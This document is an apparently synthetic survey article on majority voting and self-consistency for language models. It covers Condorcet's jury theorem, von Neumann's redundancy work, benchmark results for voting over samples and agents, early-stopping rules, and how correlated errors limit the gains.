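# Majority voting and self-consistency among language model samples and agent ensembles

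## How voting over model answers works and what reliability theory promises

Majority voting among language models means collecting many answers to the same question and keeping the most common one. The votes may come from one model that answers repeatedly, several models that each answer once, or a group of agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. Researchers call the single-model form self-consistency. It needs more computing but no further training or human grading, so it is one of the simplest ways to try to make a model's answers more reliable.

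In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a jury that decides by majority does better than a single juror, and in the 1950s mathematicians asked how to build a dependable computer out of parts that sometimes misfire. Both found that redundancy, meaning extra copies that do the same job, helps a great deal if each copy is good enough and the copies do not all fail together. It is much less clear whether language models meet these conditions.

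### Why one question gets several answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure picks one. If the procedure always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, the same question should produce the same text every time. If it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, two runs can diverge at any token, and the rest of the text depends on which token was drawn. A complete answer generated by random drawing is called a sample.

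Temperature controls how often sampling picks tokens other than the most likely one. Each token's probability is raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. For two tokens with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.84 and 0.16, and 2 flattens them to about 0.60 and 0.40. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Some systems also sample only from the most likely tokens, such as the top forty.

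Randomness matters more when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Asked how many cars are in a car park that had 3 before 2 more arrived, a model can reply "5" at once, or it can first write that there were 3 cars, 2 more arrived, and 3 + 2 = 5. Researchers call the longer form a chain of thought. They first got models to produce it by putting a few worked examples before the question. In a chain of a dozen sentences, the reasoning can vary at many points, and some of the variations contain mistakes.

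### Sampling, extracting and counting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) made use of this variety in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model with worked examples (eight for arithmetic) and, in their main experiments, drew 40 outputs per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. A short program extracted the final answer from each output. For arithmetic it took the first number after the words "The answer is", and for commonsense questions the whole string after those words. The program discarded the reasoning and returned the most frequent final answer.

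In one example from Wang and colleagues, a woman sells her spare eggs at $2 each. Two of the three outputs shown reach $18 through different sentences and the third makes a mistake along the way, so the vote returns $18. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct chains of reasoning tend to reach the same final answer even when their steps differ, while faulty chains tend to reach different answers. Much of what follows depends on how often this is true.

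They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that sample, adjusted for length. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, Google's PaLM model reached 74.1% with these weights and 74.4% with a plain count, compared with 56.5% for greedy decoding. The weights made little difference because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong outputs, so those probabilities were little help in picking out the good samples.

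Counting votes works only if answers can match, as numbers, multiple-choice letters and short strings can. Two essays on the same subject almost never will. Wang and colleagues restricted the method to questions with a fixed set of answers, but suggested that it could extend to open text with a good test of whether two answers agree.

They call their rule a majority vote, as most of this literature does, but their formula picks the answer with the largest count even if that count is less than half, which makes it a plurality vote. If 14 of 40 samples answer 18, 9 answer 26 and the other 17 scatter over a dozen other numbers, then 18 wins with 35% of the votes. The two rules give the same result when a question has only two possible answers. With more answers they can differ a lot, because a plurality can be right even when most of the samples are wrong.

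Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If its errors fall evenly on six wrong answers, each appears 10% of the time. Taking three votes, with ties broken at random, raises the chance of a correct result from 40% to 47%, and enough votes raise it arbitrarily close to 100%. If the errors all fall on a single wrong answer, which then appears 60% of the time, three votes lower the chance to 35% and fifteen lower it to 21%. Per-question accuracy, the chance that one sample answers this particular question correctly, is 40% in both cases. As samples accumulate, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote converges on the answer the model gives most often, its modal answer.

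### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's setting is a question with two possible answers, one of them right. An odd number n of voters each get it right with probability p, none of them influenced by the others, and the majority decides. The chance that exactly k voters are right is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The majority is right whenever k is more than half of n, so its chance of being right is

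P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

With three voters at p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, which makes 0.784 together. Other cases work the same way:

| Chance that one vote is right | 3 votes | 5 votes | 15 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.050 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.519 | 0.531 |
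| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.950 |

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that makes it plain where the gain comes from. Add two voters to an odd group. The newcomers can change the verdict only if the group was a single vote away from the other side. Where the right answer led by one, both newcomers must be wrong to spoil it; where the wrong answer led by one, both must be right to rescue it. With n = 2m + 1, the difference between the rescues and the spoilings is

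P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) × (2p − 1).

Only the last factor can be negative, so with each added pair the chance of a correct verdict rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below. The gains shrink as pairs are added. At p = 0.7, the first added pair raises the chance by 0.084, the second by 0.053 and the third by 0.037. Shteingart and colleagues also prove that if both answers are equally likely beforehand, no other way of combining such votes makes fewer errors than majority voting.

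Under the theorem, majority voting eventually works with any voters better than a coin toss, but at the accuracy in the row for 0.51 it takes a very large number of votes. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, derives a number of votes that suffices for any chosen error rate. To push the error below 1% with perfect counting, his formula gives 55 votes when each vote is right 70% of the time, 227 at 60%, and about 23,000 at 51%. The formula gives somewhat more votes than necessary, but the number needed does grow steeply as accuracy approaches one half, so voters barely better than chance are of little practical use.

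### When the vote counter fails too

A jury delivers one verdict, and its votes can be counted without error. Reliability is harder to achieve in a computer, because each of many thousands of steps uses the results of earlier steps, and the component that counts the votes can also fail. Von Neumann (1952) addressed this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given at the California Institute of Technology and published in 1956. His example is a one-bit memory that refreshes itself on every cycle and errs with probability e each time. After s cycles, the bit is still right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2e)^s. With an error rate of 1% per cycle, that probability is 0.57 after a hundred cycles, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

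His remedy was to run three copies of a network and feed their outputs into a majority gate, a component with three inputs that outputs whatever value at least two of them carry. Let d be the chance that any one input is wrong, independently of the others, and e the chance that the gate itself flips its result. Two or more inputs are wrong with probability 3d² − 2d³. The output is wrong if bad inputs mislead a working gate or if a faulty gate spoils good inputs, and adding up these two possibilities gives the error that the gate passes to the next layer:

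new error = e + (1 − 2e)(3d² − 2d³).

Suppose a gate fails 1% of the time and its inputs are wrong 30% of the time. Over successive layers, the error falls from 0.30 to 0.22, 0.13, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.011, then settles at about 0.0103, just above the gate's own failure rate. If the gate instead fails 20% of the time, the error grows even when the inputs are wrong only 10% of the time. It rises to 0.22, 0.27 and 0.31, and continues towards 0.5, where the output carries no information about the right answer.

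The border between these two outcomes is at e = 1/6. The new error equals the old one when d = ½, and otherwise only where (1 − 2e)d² − (1 − 2e)d + e = 0. That equation has solutions below one half only if e is less than 1/6. In that case, the error converges to a stable, low level from any starting point under one half, and for small e this level is near e + 3e². If e is 1/6 or more, no such level exists, and an error under one half grows with every extra layer of voting.

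A threshold is a fixed failure rate for the parts of a system. If the parts fail less often than this, a suitable design can carry out a computation of any length with bounded final error, but if they fail more often, the design breaks down however many copies one adds. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, calls a threshold tight if any function can be computed with bounded error below it and universal computation is impossible at or above it. Thresholds matter in practice because, below them, a longer computation needs more parts but not more reliable ones.

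The main weakness of the original construction was the number of components it needed. Using three copies of the network at every level triples the number of components with each step of depth. Von Neumann calculated that a computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 of them, which he put somewhat above the supposed number of electrons in the universe. The limit on how often gates could fail also turned out to be far stricter than 1/6. A gate that does useful work takes in three different signals rather than three copies of one, and an error in any of them may spoil its output, so its error can reach e + 3d. The voting layers have to correct these errors at every step, and his rigorous proof covered only gates that fail less than 0.73% of the time. Norton (2026), in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, finds the same effect in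 networks of simple threshold units. If the units take k inputs each, replicating all of them no longer protects against random output flips once the flip rate passes 1/(2k).

A second design, multiplexing, needed far fewer components. It replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires and reads the bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of them are on and as "no" if at most 7% are. With gates that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions with probability 0.027, and one of 10,000 with probability 1.6 × 10^−10. Von Neumann calculated that a machine of 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000-fold redundancy to run eight hours between errors; 25% more redundancy would have made it 1,600 times more reliable. He judged the method impractical with the components of his day. However, according to the later theory summarised in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence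 of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023), the overhead grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the circuit's size to the acceptable error.

A machine with a single output wire can never be more reliable than the last gate before that wire. Multiplexing also avoids this limit, because it carries the output on a bundle of wires that does not depend on any single gate.

The 1/6 figure applies to only one design. Sun extends the analysis to majority gates with more inputs and finds that five inputs tolerate a gate failure rate of about 0.23 and fifteen about 0.34. The tolerable rate approaches one half as inputs are added. Sun also rederives William Evans and Leonard Schulman's result that reliable computation with three-input gates of any kind is impossible when the gate failure rate exceeds roughly 0.21.

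### What has to hold for language models

In a vote over model samples, the counter is a few lines of ordinary code, so e is practically zero. With e = 0, the gate formula reduces to 3d² − 2d³, which is the error rate of Condorcet's jury of three. If the inputs are wrong 30% of the time, the output is wrong 21.6% of the time. The program that extracts the answers can still misread one occasionally, but this problem is small and easy to check. If another language model reads the answers and chooses among them, e becomes that model's error rate, which is no longer negligible, and the system can be no more reliable than that model.

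If the votes are counted reliably, the result depends on the voters. Condorcet required each voter to have a better than one-half chance of being right, but language models mostly face questions with many possible answers, where the right answer need only be likelier than any single wrong one. Tan and colleagues study gates that output the most common of their inputs when each input can take q values instead of two, and they assume that errors fall evenly on the q − 1 wrong values. With enough inputs, such gates can work reliably at any error rate below (q − 1)/q, which is 90% for ten possible values. Evenly spread errors are the best case for voting. If all the errors fall on one wrong answer, the right answer again needs a chance above one half.

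Some evidence suggests that models often get part of this benefit. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, measured votes among copies of small models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On open-ended questions, the votes can beat what a simple right-or-wrong voting formula predicts, because the wrong answers were spread over many values. This finding may not carry over to larger models, whose wrong answers may well be more alike.

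The other condition is that votes fail independently. In von Neumann's multiplexed design, one wire often splits into three, which are then all right or all wrong together. He therefore added a stage that shuffles the wires before each round of voting, since errors might otherwise reinforce each other and persist. He also admitted that a constant failure rate, the same for every part and unaffected by past inputs, was "an unrealistic assumption".

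Repeated samples from one model can't be scrambled this way. Each sample uses fresh random draws, so the samples are independent for a fixed question. But they all come from the same weights and prompt, so if the model tends to misread a question, it tends to misread it in every sample. Ferreira calls copies of one model "a maximally correlated ensemble" for this reason. Different models have separate draws and different weights, but they may have learned from much the same text.

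Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the independence of voters and their competence are in basic tension, and that the famous conclusion that huge groups are infallible depends on unjustified premises. They do defend the milder claim that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones. The same tension arises when the voters are samples from a language model. The samples are independent for any one fixed question, but then the model must be good enough on that question. The model may look good enough when averaged over a whole benchmark, but then its samples are no longer independent, because they go wrong together on questions that are hard for the model.

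Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of two-choice questions correctly. If it has a 0.7 chance of being right on every question, a majority vote over fifteen samples raises its accuracy to 95%. If it is always right on half the questions and has a 0.4 chance on the rest, its average is still 70%, but the same vote lowers its accuracy to about 61%. In this second case, two samples are both wrong on 18% of the questions, twice the 9% that independent errors would produce. Both models have the same benchmark score, so telling them apart requires sampling each question many times.

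## The view that more votes make unreliable models reliable

Some researchers expect voting to make an unreliable model reliable. They build on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that faulty reasoning leads to scattered answers, and conclude that enough votes will pick out the correct answer even if most samples are wrong.

### Why wrong answers split the vote

A model can get a maths problem wrong by dropping a term, misreading a number or dividing instead of multiplying, and these slips usually lead to different wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1. It is wrong 70% of the time, so if the question had only two possible answers, voting would make it wrong more often, by Condorcet's theorem. But here the right answer is three times as likely as any wrong one. The table gives the chance that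 the vote picks the right answer, with ties broken at random.

| Votes | Chance the vote is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.43 |
| 15 | 0.68 |
| 40 | 0.92 |

With 40 votes, the right answer gets 12 on average and each wrong answer gets 4. Chance usually moves these counts by only two or three votes, so a wrong answer rarely catches up. With 100 votes, the averages are 30 and 10, and the right answer wins more than 99% of the time. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of votes, but the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

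The number of votes needed depends on the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) treat each vote as an independent draw from the same distribution of answers. If there are K possible answers and the gap is Δ, the chance that N votes fail to pick the most likely answer is at most (K − 1) × e^(−NΔ²/2). In their example, K is 8 and Δ is 0.2, so the formula guarantees an error below 5% after about 250 votes. This bound is very cautious, since the actual error is already down to 8% after 40 votes. But halving the gap does roughly quadruple the number of votes needed, and Liu and colleagues prove for the two-answer case that no method of identifying the most likely answer can avoid this kind of growth.

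### The first evidence

Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on models with 20 to 540 billion parameters and averaged each main result over ten runs. The largest model, PaLM, gained 18 points on GSM8K. On the same questions, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.0% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002, from 17.1% to 27.7% for Google's LaMDA-137B, and from 4.1% to 7.3% for UL2-20B. PaLM's gain means that on at least 18% of the questions, the right answer won the vote although greedy decoding had missed it. The scattered-errors argument predicts that voting will correct mistakes in this way.

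The first few samples matter most. Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy for LaMDA at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples and found that it kept rising but soon flattened, so they suggested starting with 5 or 10. UL2 followed this pattern on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, scoring 19.7% with one sample, 24.9% with five, 25.3% with ten and 26.9% with forty. Greedy decoding scored 23.6%, about four points more than a single random sample, so part of the gain from voting only made up for the loss from sampling. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems on which UL2 still did very poorly, accuracy was still rising between ten samples (12.3%) and forty (15.0%).

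Several of their other experiments support the idea that varied reasoning matters. Voting over 40 greedy answers from LaMDA, each prompted with the worked examples in a different order, gave 19.2% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 27.7% for 40 random samples. Voting also helped less when the model wrote bare equations instead of sentences, raising accuracy from 5.0% to 6.5%. They attributed this to the shorter text leaving less room for variation.

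Voting barely helped when the model could not do the task. UL2 scored zero at joining the last letters of four words, with or without the vote. When asked whether a coin was still heads up after four possible flips, it was right 50.4% of the time with one answer and 50.5% with a vote over forty. This matches Condorcet's formula, which predicts no gain from adding voters who are each right half the time.

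These results are from 2022, and GSM8K now leaves much less room for improvement. In 2026, when nine commercial and open models each answered its questions once, the best model scored 95.7% and a vote of all nine scored 97.3%.

### Many small models against one large one

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, made the boldest claim for voting. They argued that simply adding agents improves performance, with no need for elaborate prompts or for agents that talk to one another. Their "agents" were mostly just repeated samples from one model. For answers that rarely match exactly, such as computer programs, they replaced the count with a measure of overlap in wording and kept the program most similar to all the others. They took up to 40 samples per question and averaged over ten runs:

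| Model | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, 40 votes | MATH, one answer | MATH, 40 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 35% | 59% | 3% | 9% |
| Llama2-70B | 54% | 74% | 5% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73% | 85% | 29% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | not tested | 40% | not tested |

GSM8K is a set of math problems much easier than the competition problems in MATH. On GSM8K, a vote over about 15 samples from the 13-billion-parameter Llama2 model matched a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter model, and a vote over 40 samples was five points ahead.

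This comparison somewhat favors the small model. If the compute needed for an answer is proportional to the number of parameters, 15 answers from the small model take nearly three times as much compute as one from the large model. The large model also gains from voting, and with 40 votes it was 15 points ahead again. The result is still useful to anyone who can run only a small model, or who can run many copies of it at once.

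Li and colleagues also concluded that voting helps more on harder tasks, because Llama2-13B's score tripled on MATH but rose by only 69% on GSM8K. In percentage points, however, the gains were larger on GSM8K (12 to 24) than on MATH (6 to 10), and a model that goes from 3% to 9% is still wrong on 91% of the questions.

An artificial task for GPT-3.5-Turbo separated three kinds of difficulty. The model had to multiply pairs of random whole numbers, add up the products and name the interval that contained the total. Larger numbers made each step harder, more pairs meant more steps, and more intervals made a lucky guess less likely.

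- As the numbers grew from at most 10 to at most 400, the gain from voting rose, peaked at 100 to 200, and then fell. Li and colleagues suggest that the hardest sums were beyond the model's reasoning. If a model can only guess, its votes spread evenly over all the intervals, including the right one, and no answer leads.
- As the number of pairs rose from one to eight, the gain grew, from 4 to 18 points in an easy setting and from 16 to 48 in a harder one.
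- With more intervals to choose from, accuracy fell. Choosing among 8 broad intervals first and then among the narrow ones inside the winner raised accuracy on the 32-interval version from 21% to 31%.

They also tried voting on each step before the model went on to the next, and this worked better than voting only on the final answer. A later experiment applied this idea to a task of a million steps.

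### Newer models and misspelled questions

Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, repeated Li and colleagues' procedure with six newer open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. They used four sets of maths questions and between 1 and 25 votes. Averaged over all models and conditions, accuracy rose from 65.8% with one sample to 77.4% with 25. Five votes gave about 60% of this gain and ten votes more than 80%. In a smaller experiment, increasing the number of votes to 50 gave almost no further gain.

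The gains varied widely between models around these averages. On the original questions, 20 votes raised accuracy from 53% to 78% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 40% to 58% for Mistral-7B, but only from 84% to 87% for Gemma-3-12B. Wang and colleagues had found that larger models gained more, but even their largest models got just over half of GSM8K right with one answer. Both results are consistent with voting helping most at middling accuracy, where the model is often wrong but the right answer is still its most common one. Voting helps little at 5% accuracy, because the right answer is seldom the most common, or at 95%, because few errors remain.

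Alavi and colleagues also altered the questions without changing their meaning, by inserting random punctuation marks or replacing words with real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history. The models scored 68.8% on the clean questions with one sample, 76.0% with five and 78.9% with ten. On the misspelled versions, they scored 60.6%, 67.4% and 70.2%. Voting over ten samples raised both scores by about 10 points, and the gap between them stayed between 8 and 9 points.

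They say five to ten votes largely neutralise the harm from punctuation, which is true only in the sense that voting on a punctuated question does better than taking one sample on a clean one. With the heaviest punctuation, voting did not narrow the gap between clean and altered questions, which was 3.6 points for one sample and 4.2 for ten votes.

Alavi and colleagues argue that the damage to the question pushes every sample towards the same mistake. In one example, the model failed on a misspelled version of the egg-selling problem that Wang and colleagues used. In the original, the woman uses four of her eggs to bake muffins for her friends. In the misspelled version she bakes "muffins por heir friends every days Width four". The model treated the muffins as irrelevant, left out the four eggs and answered $26 instead of $18. The explanation is plausible because every sample starts from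 the same garbled sentence, but Alavi and colleagues did not measure how often the samples shared a wrong answer. Some misspellings may simply have removed information that no number of voters could recover.

### Agents that use tools

Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024), in *Aviary*, found unusually large gains from majority voting among agents with tools. They trained the small model Llama-3.1-8B to use software for manipulating DNA sequences and searching scientific papers, then tested it on two sets of multiple-choice questions: SeqQA, about DNA, and LitQA2, whose answers the agent must find in the scientific literature. The agent attempted each question 32 times, and they took the most common answer, ignoring attempts that ended without one.

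Voting added about 20 points on both sets, most of it within the first four attempts. On SeqQA, a model without tools gained only about 10 points. Narayanan and colleagues think voting helps more with a long series of tool calls because it varies more from run to run than a single written answer. Because the small model was cheap, they could run 945 attempts per SeqQA question, which raised accuracy to 89%, from 86% with 32 attempts.

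An attempt cost about $0.00066 with the small model and $0.07 with an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time. So 32 attempts with the small model cost about two cents, less than a third of the price of one attempt with the Claude agent. On SeqQA, the small model also beat the Claude agent at every number of votes. This is about the best case available for the view that many cheap attempts can replace one good one. But the test sets were small, with 140 questions in SeqQA and 49 in LitQA2, so the rise from 86% to 89% comes to about four questions.

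### Stopping when the result is clear

Drawing forty votes per question takes a lot of compute, and on easy questions most of them are unnecessary. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) proposed Adaptive-Consistency, which compares the leading answer's count with the runner-up's after each sample. Starting from the assumption that any true split between the two is equally likely, it calculates the probability that the leader really is the more common answer. It stops sampling when this probability passes 95%.

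If the leader has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, the probability equals the chance of getting at most *a* heads in *a* + *b* + 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 9 votes to 1 it is 99.4%, so another 30 samples are unnecessary. Four identical answers in a row give 96.9% and 6 votes to 1 give 96.5%, both of which are enough to stop. At 4 votes each it is 50%, so sampling continues.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the method on 17 reasoning and programming datasets with three models. On maths problems it used 13.8 samples on average instead of 40, and accuracy fell from 73.2% to 73.1%. Across all tasks it used 3.3 times fewer samples, and 7.9 times fewer in the best case, while accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed 10 samples on average, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed about 22, presumably because its answers agreed less often.

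The 95% is an average over many possible questions and can mislead on a close one. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and its first four samples agree, they agree on the less common answer about one time in six. The losses in the experiments were small, which suggests that such close questions were rare or that a longer vote would often have got them wrong too.

Later methods save about as much. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also uses confidence scores to update each candidate answer's probability as samples come in. On five reasoning benchmarks, it cut the average number of calls from 16 to 6.7 and stayed within 0.4 points of the full vote.

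*EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) polls nine different models one at a time and stops only when the leading answer's lead over the runner-up is larger than the number of models still to vote. The leading answer can then no longer lose, so the method doesn't need to estimate probabilities. Five identical answers are enough. To stop sooner, it first asks the models that agreed most often with the final vote on similar earlier questions.

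The method queried 5.84 models on average instead of 9, used 44% less text, and matched the full vote's average accuracy of 87.0%. The rule accounted for most of the reduction in calls, because polling the models in random order already lowered the average to 6.32. The ordering had more effect on the amount of text, since some models write much longer answers than others. Easy questions needed fewer models. Five were enough to settle 90% of GSM8K questions but only a third of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

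This rule cannot change the outcome of a vote if early stopping and the full vote draw on the same answers. Yet in their error analysis, Liu and colleagues list seven of the 198 GPQA questions where early stopping gave a wrong answer and the full vote a right one. The models may have answered differently when called again, but Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### What has to be true

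Early stopping keeps the computation needed for voting manageable. But as *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) puts it, self-consistency only estimates the modal answer, so the case for more votes depends on that answer being correct for the question.

The other assumptions are easier to meet. Samples from one model are independent for any fixed question. The leading answer must also be far enough ahead for the lead to be detectable within the sampling budget, and a rule can check this from the votes. BARS, the method of Liu, Li and colleagues, returns no answer when the lead looks too small. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it drew 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight but gave no answer to 18.8% of the questions. On MATH, it gave no answer to about half of the questions and was right on 82.5% of the rest.

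Declining to answer helps when the votes are spread out, but not when they agree on a mistake. Liu and colleagues point out that their rule identifies a wrong favourite with the same confidence as a right one. Aghazadeh and colleagues also note that self-consistency fails when the correct answer is infrequent.

Voting raised average accuracy in nearly every experiment above, so on those benchmarks the right answer must often be the most common one, even when single samples are unreliable. But the average can rise even when voting lowers accuracy on some questions, and on hard questions accuracy can fall as votes are added. If a model gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, Adaptive-Consistency will usually stop after four samples and return that answer.

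## The view that a vote only returns the model's usual answer

A vote can't fix a mistake that a model makes in most of its samples, and some researchers see this as central to understanding the method. They hold that a vote only finds the answer the model gives most often, and that more samples only make that finding more certain. On this view, voting adds nothing to what the model can do, and the model and the prompt already determine whether its most common answer is right.

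### What a vote converges to

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) state this view as a theorem in *Inference Scaling Laws*. As the number of samples per question grows, the accuracy of the vote converges exponentially to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. The model's average accuracy does not determine this limit. If a model is right 30% of the time on every question, the vote approaches 100% accuracy when no single wrong answer is as common as the right one. If a model is right 45% of the time on every question but its errors on each question are all the same answer, the vote's accuracy approaches zero.

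In the theorem, the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of the chains of reasoning that lead to it. Suppose the most likely chain has probability 0.3 and ends in 26, while five other chains have probability 0.12 each and end in 18. Picking the most likely chain gives 26, but the vote returns 18, which has a total probability of 0.6. So a vote can beat greedy decoding by a wide margin, as it did for PaLM, without adding anything to the model's distribution of answers.

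As the number of samples grows, the chance that a vote gets a given question right tends to either 0 or 1, depending on whether the right answer is the model's most common one. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) concludes from this that rewording the prompt to get more varied samples helps anyone who can recognise a right answer, because it only has to turn up once. Rewording helps a vote only if it makes the right answer the most common one, and it can also lower the right answer's rank.

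*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) reaches a similar result by splitting samples into three groups: right answers, answers that make one main mistake, and answers that count for neither. A question's "deceptiveness" is the share of samples in the first two groups that make the mistake, and it alone determines whether a very large vote is right. If 12% of samples are right, 8% make the main mistake and 80% count for neither, a large enough vote is right, and the 80% only increase the number of samples needed.

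Close questions take far more votes to settle than clear ones. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) roughly estimates that a gap of 0.4 between the probabilities of the two most likely answers needs at most 25 samples for 95% confidence, and a gap of 0.1 needs up to 400. Accuracy curves flatten after a few dozen votes because by then the majority answer can still change only on close questions.

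The argument also covers voters that are not samples from one model. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves it for an ensemble of randomly drawn members that each answer once, and notes that the same proof covers self-consistency. If several different models vote, the result approaches the pool's modal answer, which need not be the modal answer of any member. Suppose two models each give the right answer 40% of the time. One gives the wrong answer X 50% of the time and the wrong answer Y 10%, and the other does the reverse. A large vote among samples from either model alone returns a wrong answer. An equal pool of the two gives the right answer 40% of the time and X and Y 30% each, so a large vote returns the right answer.

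### When the average voter is better than a coin

Condorcet's theorem applies to one question at a time, so an average accuracy above one half does not guarantee that voting helps. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with only one plausible wrong answer. If it is right 90% of the time on 60 of them and 30% on the other 40, its average accuracy is 66%.

| Votes | Accuracy on the 60 easier questions | Accuracy on the 40 harder questions | Overall |
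|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 66.0% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 5.0% | 62.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

The first two extra votes raise overall accuracy by 4.3 points through the easier questions and lower it by 3.4 points through the harder ones. The next two add only 1.2 points and subtract 2.1, because the model already gets nearly all the easier questions right, while its accuracy on the harder ones can still fall a lot. With 66% as the input, Condorcet's formula gives 90% accuracy for 15 votes, which is 28 points too high.

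An experimenter who used three votes would report a small gain, and one who used fifteen would report a loss. The example does not show which result is more common, since real models may have few questions like the 40 harder ones. Only question-by-question measurements can show how often more votes lower accuracy.

### Why independent samples still fail together

Even when samples are independent on each question, their errors are correlated across the 100 questions. If the first sample on a randomly picked question is wrong, the question is probably one of the 40 harder ones, so the second sample is likely to be wrong too.

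Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, warn against treating a benchmark average as the accuracy on each item. They also point out that advisers who make similar errors will agree unanimously on a wrong answer more often than independent advisers would. In the example above, five independent voters with 66% accuracy would all be wrong on 0.5% of questions, while five samples from the model are all wrong on 6.7%, about fifteen times as often.

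The correlation r between two votes measures this effect. It is zero if the model is equally accurate on every question, and one if, on each question, the model is either always right or always wrong. The correlation equals the variance of the per-question accuracies divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy. Here the variance is 0.0864 and p(1 − p) is 0.2244, so r is 0.385.

Statisticians often convert r into an effective number of votes. The average of n votes with correlation r varies as much as the average of

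n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. The formula follows from adding up the variance of each vote and the covariance of each pair. As n grows, it approaches 1/r, so with r = 0.385 even a million samples have the effect of only 2.6 independent votes. With r = 0.1 the ceiling is 10, and with r = 0.01 it is 100. These figures show how quickly even a modest correlation uses up the benefit of a large panel.

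But the formula describes how much an average varies, not how accurate a vote is. In the example, fifteen samples count as about 2.3 effective votes. Three independent votes at 66% would be right 73% of the time, yet the vote over fifteen samples is right 62% of the time, less often than a single sample. The share of right votes on any question is close to either 0.9 or 0.3, almost never near its average of 0.66, and the vote's outcome depends on whether that share is above or below one half.

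A different mix of questions has almost the same correlation but the opposite outcome. Suppose a model is always right on 70 questions and right 53% of the time on each of the other 30. The correlation is 0.38, so the effective number of votes is also capped at about 2.6. But the right answer is the model's most common answer on every question, so a large enough vote is right every time. A low effective number of votes shows that votes repeat one another, but it doesn't show whether adding more will help.

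Political scientists and economists studied correlated juries long before language models existed. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that both parts of Condorcet's theorem hold under positive correlation if the average correlation stays below a certain bound (recounted in Kaniovski, 2008). A similar bound, though not Ladha's, follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far below its average. A very large group is at least as accurate as its average member if the correlation r is below ((p − ½)/p)², where p is the average member's accuracy. At 66% accuracy the bound is just under 0.06, and the correlation in the example is more than six times that. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The second mix of questions also violates it, yet the vote there is always right once enough votes are cast.

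Kaniovski studied juries whose members are all alike. In one of his models, positive correlation makes the jury less reliable, and adding members can reduce reliability until the jury reaches a certain size, after which it improves reliability. In another family of distributions, correlation has no effect on reliability. Juries with the same average accuracy and the same correlation can therefore differ considerably in reliability, depending on the joint distribution of their members' errors.

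### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers ran into the same problem when they tried to copy the redundancy that works for hardware. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter compares the outputs and keeps the majority's. If bugs in different versions are independent, two versions will almost never fail on the same input. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply.

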